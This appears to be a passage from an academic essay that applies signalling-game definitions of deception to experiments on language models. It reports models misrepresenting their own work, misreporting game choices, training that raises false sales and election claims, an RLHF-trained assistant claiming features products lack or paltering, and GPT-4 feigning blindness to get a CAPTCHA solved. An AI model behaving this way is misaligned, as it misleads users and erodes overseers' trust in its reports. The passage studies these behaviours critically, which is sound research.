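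Neither test requires the model to gain anything or the user to lose anything. OpenAI is concerned about deception because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because such behaviour may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of safety. Both reasons apply even if the user got the code she wanted. Astra failed both tests less often than its predecessor, but OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the results don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

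Anthropic seems to use a broader notion. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists truthfulness, calibration and non-deception as parts of honesty. Non-deception means not creating false impressions, through framing or otherwise, so a model can fail without stating anything false. This wording doesn't mention a gain or a loss either. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places user wellbeing under safeguards, and the alignment assessment concerns the risk of catastrophic harm.

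The broken search tool shows that such a count can give a very different result from a definition based on accuracy. Suppose the tool fails one time in ten, and the model admits this in four cases out of five. A user who knows these rates and gets an answer with no warning should lower her probability that the search failed from 10 percent to about 2 percent, so the missing warning misleads her when the search did fail. If the model never admitted a failure, her probability would stay at 10 percent. OpenAI's test would record a failure rate of 20 percent for the first model and 100 percent for the second, yet only the first misleads a user who has learned how it behaves, though the second does mislead users who still expect a warning.

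## What experiments with artificial agents show

Tests like OpenAI's count misleading messages but don't record how those messages affect the people who receive them. To distinguish exploitative from cooperative signalling, an experiment also has to measure the receiver's payoff and compare it with a baseline. Few experiments with artificial agents do this, and even fewer vary how much the players' interests overlap.

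### Learning agents on a circle

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), by Noukhovitch and colleagues, describes an early experiment with a sender and a receiver. Each player has a target on a circle. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a point on the circle. Each player's loss is the distance in degrees between that point and their own target. The angle between the two targets ranges from 0° (fully shared interests) to 180° (fully opposed interests). A receiver who learns nothing ends up 90° from either target on average, so 90° is the silence baseline for both players.

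If the targets are 120° apart, a point halfway between them gives each player a loss of 60°, which is better for both than silence. If the targets are 180° apart, the two losses add up to 180° wherever the receiver goes, so the game is constant-sum.

Earlier work in machine learning had reported only failures when competing agents tried to learn to communicate. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that partly competing agents could learn to communicate using standard learning algorithms, and that they communicated more when their interests were closer. They distinguish communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, which benefits one at the other's expense. They found manipulation mainly by the receiver.

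This fits the earlier argument that a receiver who adapts can't average less than his silence baseline, while a sender can. With targets 120° apart, a receiver who learned his target's exact location would have no loss, and the sender's loss would be 120°, 30° more than under silence. Martínez's claim that receivers can have power over senders therefore has some experimental support, at least for small neural networks in an abstract game.

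### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the sender's role in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one message. They used five biases from 0 to 0.12 and collected 39,569 messages. For the receiver, they fitted a statistical procedure to each model's messages, so it was well adapted to that model's behaviour.

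In the most informative equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 0.12 reports only whether the state is above or below 0.26. The models instead typically stated the true state plus their bias, and the receiver learned to subtract the bias. The table compares the resulting losses with those in that equilibrium. The receiver's losses with the models are inferred from the sender's median losses, assuming that the receiver's errors average out to zero.

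| Bias | Receiver, equilibrium | Receiver, with the models | Sender, equilibrium | Sender, with the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | under 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | under 0.0001 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0011 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0019 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

If the sender stayed silent, the receiver would lose 0.083 at every bias. He therefore gets about 98 percent of the value of full information even at the largest bias, compared with 58 percent in the equilibrium.

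The exaggeration gains the sender nothing, because the receiver corrects for it. If he believed the false numbers instead, the sender would get exactly the act she wanted, and he would lose the square of the bias. At a bias of 0.12, he would lose 0.0144, which is less than half of what he loses in the equilibrium, where the sender's messages are true but vague and he interprets them correctly.

It made almost no difference whether the prompt told a model to maximize its payoff or to be honest. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the models a hint by telling them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other four almost never did. But the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

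Vagueness lowers the sender's payoff as well as the receiver's in this game, so we shouldn't conclude that the models gave up an advantage in order to be honest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the next experiment should use a setting where vagueness benefits the sender. The three-state game would be suitable, because the females gain by pooling states 1 and 2.

The experiment also shows how easily a simulated receiver can distort the results. The original procedure read only the first number in each message, so it treated "Interval 7" as the number 7. As a result, it classified GPT-5.5 as distinguishing only two intervals when the model was stating the boundaries of all seven. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the mistake by checking the messages directly. With a corrected receiver, the measured information rose from 0.17 to 0.54 on a scale where full disclosure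 is 1. A receiver's loss may therefore come from misreading a message rather than from anything the sender withheld.

### Misreporting a choice

The models in that experiment had nothing to gain from misleading an adapted receiver. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested 18 models in games where they could gain by misleading the other player. A model chose between options A and B, then wrote a message to the other player, who would choose next. No prompt told the model to deceive. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as a misreport if it stated a different choice from the one the model had made.

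Under a functional definition adapted from research on animals, a misreport is deceptive if a rational player who believed it would act in a way that helped the model achieve the goal in its instructions.

Each model played each version of the game 144 times. In Matching Pennies, the players' interests are opposed. In Stag Hunt, both get the most if they coordinate on A. In a third game, which Taylor and Bergen call Nihilism, every outcome pays nothing. Eleven of the 18 models misreported significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, but only four did so compared with Stag Hunt. (The paper's discussion gives the second number as one, although its results name four models.)

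The most useful comparison keeps the payoffs of Matching Pennies and varies whether the message comes before or after the other player chooses. A misreport can influence the choice only if it comes before. Eleven models misreported more often in that case. A functional definition requires misreports to depend on what they can achieve, and this comparison is better evidence of that than a count of falsehoods.

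The Stag Hunt results are harder to interpret. In 244 trials, a model said it had chosen A but chose B, and the reverse happened in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models may be protecting themselves, because B yields 10 whatever the other player does. That explains why a model would choose B, but not why it would misreport the choice. Once it has chosen B, its payoff is fixed, and a partner who believes the message gets 0 instead of 10. The misreport harms the partner without benefiting the model, so it isn't deception under a definition that requires the sender to benefit.

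Taylor and Bergen don't report the other player's losses. They also appeal to a credulous receiver, which affects which models seem most deceptive. The highest rate of misreporting in Matching Pennies was about 50 percent. If a model chooses A and B equally often and misreports half the time, its messages carry no information, so they can't mislead a player who knows how it behaves. If it misreports only one time in five, each misreport lowers the probability that player assigns to the true choice from 50 to 20 percent. A higher rate of misreporting therefore means more deception of credulous players, but not necessarily of players who know how the model behaves.

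Taylor and Bergen compare opposed, largely aligned and absent interests but not the cases in between, so their games don't directly test partly shared interests. They suggest that future work could gradually change the payoffs from Stag Hunt to Matching Pennies. Most of the models they tested are also several generations old, including Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4 Turbo.

### Training models to win over an audience

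When a game exists only in a prompt, a model's payoff is just a number in that prompt and doesn't change the model's later behaviour. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied something closer to natural selection by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on messages that simulated audiences had preferred. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Simulated customers, voters and readers then chose between pairs of messages.

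The audience's interests partly overlap with the sender's. A shopper benefits from an accurate pitch for a product that suits her, but the sender gains whenever she picks its pitch. The table gives the results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. Another language model checked the messages for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other two tasks).

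| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The relative increases that El and Zou emphasize are much more dramatic than the absolute rates. Their abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which went from 2.3 to 2.6 percent of pitches. Both figures are for the Llama model, but they come from different training methods.

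Most of the gain in sales can't have come from the misrepresentation that the checker found. Even if every flagged pitch from the trained Llama model had won, these pitches would have added only 1.3 points to a 50 percent win rate, whereas the model gained 5.9 points. The Qwen model misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely rose. On social media, the Llama model gained readers with less disinformation than before.

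Under Fallis and Lewis's definition, we need to know whether a false claim helps a message win. El and Zou show that false claims usually became more common as the models became more persuasive. To show that the false claims caused the increase in persuasiveness, they would need to compare pitches that differ only in the false claim. This would be easy in one of their examples, where a trained model describes a watch case as silicone although the product description doesn't mention the material. A researcher could show shoppers the same pitch with and without the word "silicone".

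El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's product descriptions on people, who preferred them to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices, so the sender's gain isn't limited to simulated shoppers. But neither the people nor the simulated audiences experienced the consequences of their choices, so El and Zou did not measure the receiver's loss against any baseline.

### The assistant that seldom says no

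In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring what the receiver loses. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that evaluators rate highly. In their simulated marketplace, a shopper sees only the prices of three products and asks an assistant about a feature she wants. The researchers control whether the assistant is told that the cheapest product has the feature, that it lacks it, or neither. Each condition has 1,200 scenarios.

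The table shows how often the Llama-3-8b model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 percent of the model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's "internal belief" from the probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers. They conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them.

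The experiment provides the state, the message and the sender's reward in training, which is enough to apply some of the rival definitions. The trained assistant might claim that the product has a feature it lacks.

| Definition | Deceptive? | What we would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Probably | The rating and the shopper's choice if she knew the truth |
| Fallis and Lewis | Probably | Whether the claim earns a higher rating because she believes it |
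| Sobel | Yes | Nothing more |
| Godfrey-Smith | Unclear | The shopper's payoffs and how often cheap products have the feature |
| McWhirter | Unclear | How other assistants use the same claim |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Probably | Whether such claims spread in training because they misinformed evaluators |

The claim is easiest to classify as deceptive under Sobel's definition, because the assistant could have said that the feature was absent, which would have brought the shopper closer to the truth. The claim also misleads her by Fallis and Lewis's standard, because it lowers her probability that the feature is absent from 33 to 27 percent if the three conditions are equally likely. Before training, the same false claim would have lowered it to 10 percent. Training made false claims so common that each one became less misleading to a shopper who knows how the assistant behaves.

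The result for the unknown condition is stranger if the assistant's ignorance is treated as a separate state. After training, a claim that the feature is present slightly raises the probability that the assistant doesn't know, from 33.3 to 33.8 percent. By both the Brier and the logarithmic rule, this claim doesn't mislead an adapted shopper, even though the assistant makes it 84.5 percent of the time when it has no evidence. The claim did mislead her before training, when the assistant made it without evidence much less often.

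None of this shows whether the shopper is exploited, because we don't know what she would have got by ignoring the assistant. To illustrate why this matters, we can invent some payoffs and leave out the unknown condition. The cheapest product gives the shopper 10 if it has the feature and nothing if it doesn't. A more expensive product that certainly has the feature gives her 6. If she trusts the assistant, she buys the cheapest product when the assistant says it has the feature and the more expensive one otherwise.

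| Share of cheapest products with the feature | Ignores the assistant | Trusts it before training | Trusts it after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 6.00 | 6.69 | 4.59 |
| One half | 6.00 | 7.40 | 5.92 |
| Two thirds | 6.67 | 8.10 | 7.25 |

The assistant behaves the same in every row. After training, it leaves a trusting shopper worse off than silence would if a third or half of the cheapest products have the feature, but better off if two thirds do. This share, the missing prior, also determines the result of Godfrey-Smith's test in Fallis and Lewis's version. If half of the products have the feature, false claims would give the shopper a reason to stop trusting the assistant once they were frequent enough, and at 67.9 percent they already are. If two thirds have it, false claims would never give her that reason, even if the assistant always claimed that the feature was present.

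Liang and colleagues measured how much utility evaluators got from their eventual purchases, and estimated how this changed when an answer contained different kinds of misleading language. After training, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using literally true statements to create a false impression. It was associated with a fall in utility of 0.89, compared with 0.49 before training. Unverified claims were associated with a fall of 0.53.

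Paltering is relevant to the dispute about withheld information. An assistant can palter by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk. On Shea and colleagues' account, this may not be deception, because no signal need be false. Yet the shoppers lost more when the assistant paltered than when it made unsupported claims. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the assistant may palter most often when the products are poor, which would disappoint a shopper anyway. The baseline is also an answer from the same assistant without paltering, rather than silence or full disclosure.

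### Anecdotes, controls and talk of minds

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They warn against relying on striking anecdotes, drawing conclusions without proper hypotheses and controls, and describing behaviour in terms of human mental states without enough evidence. Taylor and Bergen cite these criticisms and mention a well-known anecdote in which GPT-4 pretended to be vision-impaired to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. A single episode can't show how often a model would do this, or whether it would have said the same thing with nothing to gain.

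A functional definition largely avoids the problem with mental states. Taylor and Bergen compare their models to birds that feign injury, whose behaviour can mislead a predator whatever the birds intend. Liang and colleagues' main result, that the assistant's answers depended less on the product information after training, can also be stated without mentioning beliefs. But researchers can reintroduce mental states by choosing a payoff for the model. If they call a number in a prompt the model's reward, they still have to show that the number affects the model's behaviour.

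Functional definitions leave the problems of anecdotes and missing controls unsolved, and arguably make them more pressing. Under these definitions, a deceptive signal is one that persists because it misleads. This is a claim about causes and about a pattern of behaviour over time, so a single false message can't establish it, however intentional the message looks.

When language models play a game repeatedly, messages might make their behaviour more stable because of their content, because any text would have the same effect, or because of whom the models think the messages come from. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) treats these as separate hypotheses. Experiments need controls to distinguish them, because if any text would have the same effect, the models' response isn't evidence that the content misled them.

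The marketplace experiment could include a similar control. Researchers could train one copy of the assistant on ratings from evaluators who see only the prices, and another on ratings from evaluators who also see each product's features. If false claims became equally common in both copies, evaluators' belief in them couldn't explain their spread. If they spread only in the first copy, that copy would have learned to make them because they misled evaluators, much as the predatory firefly's flash evolved because it misled males.
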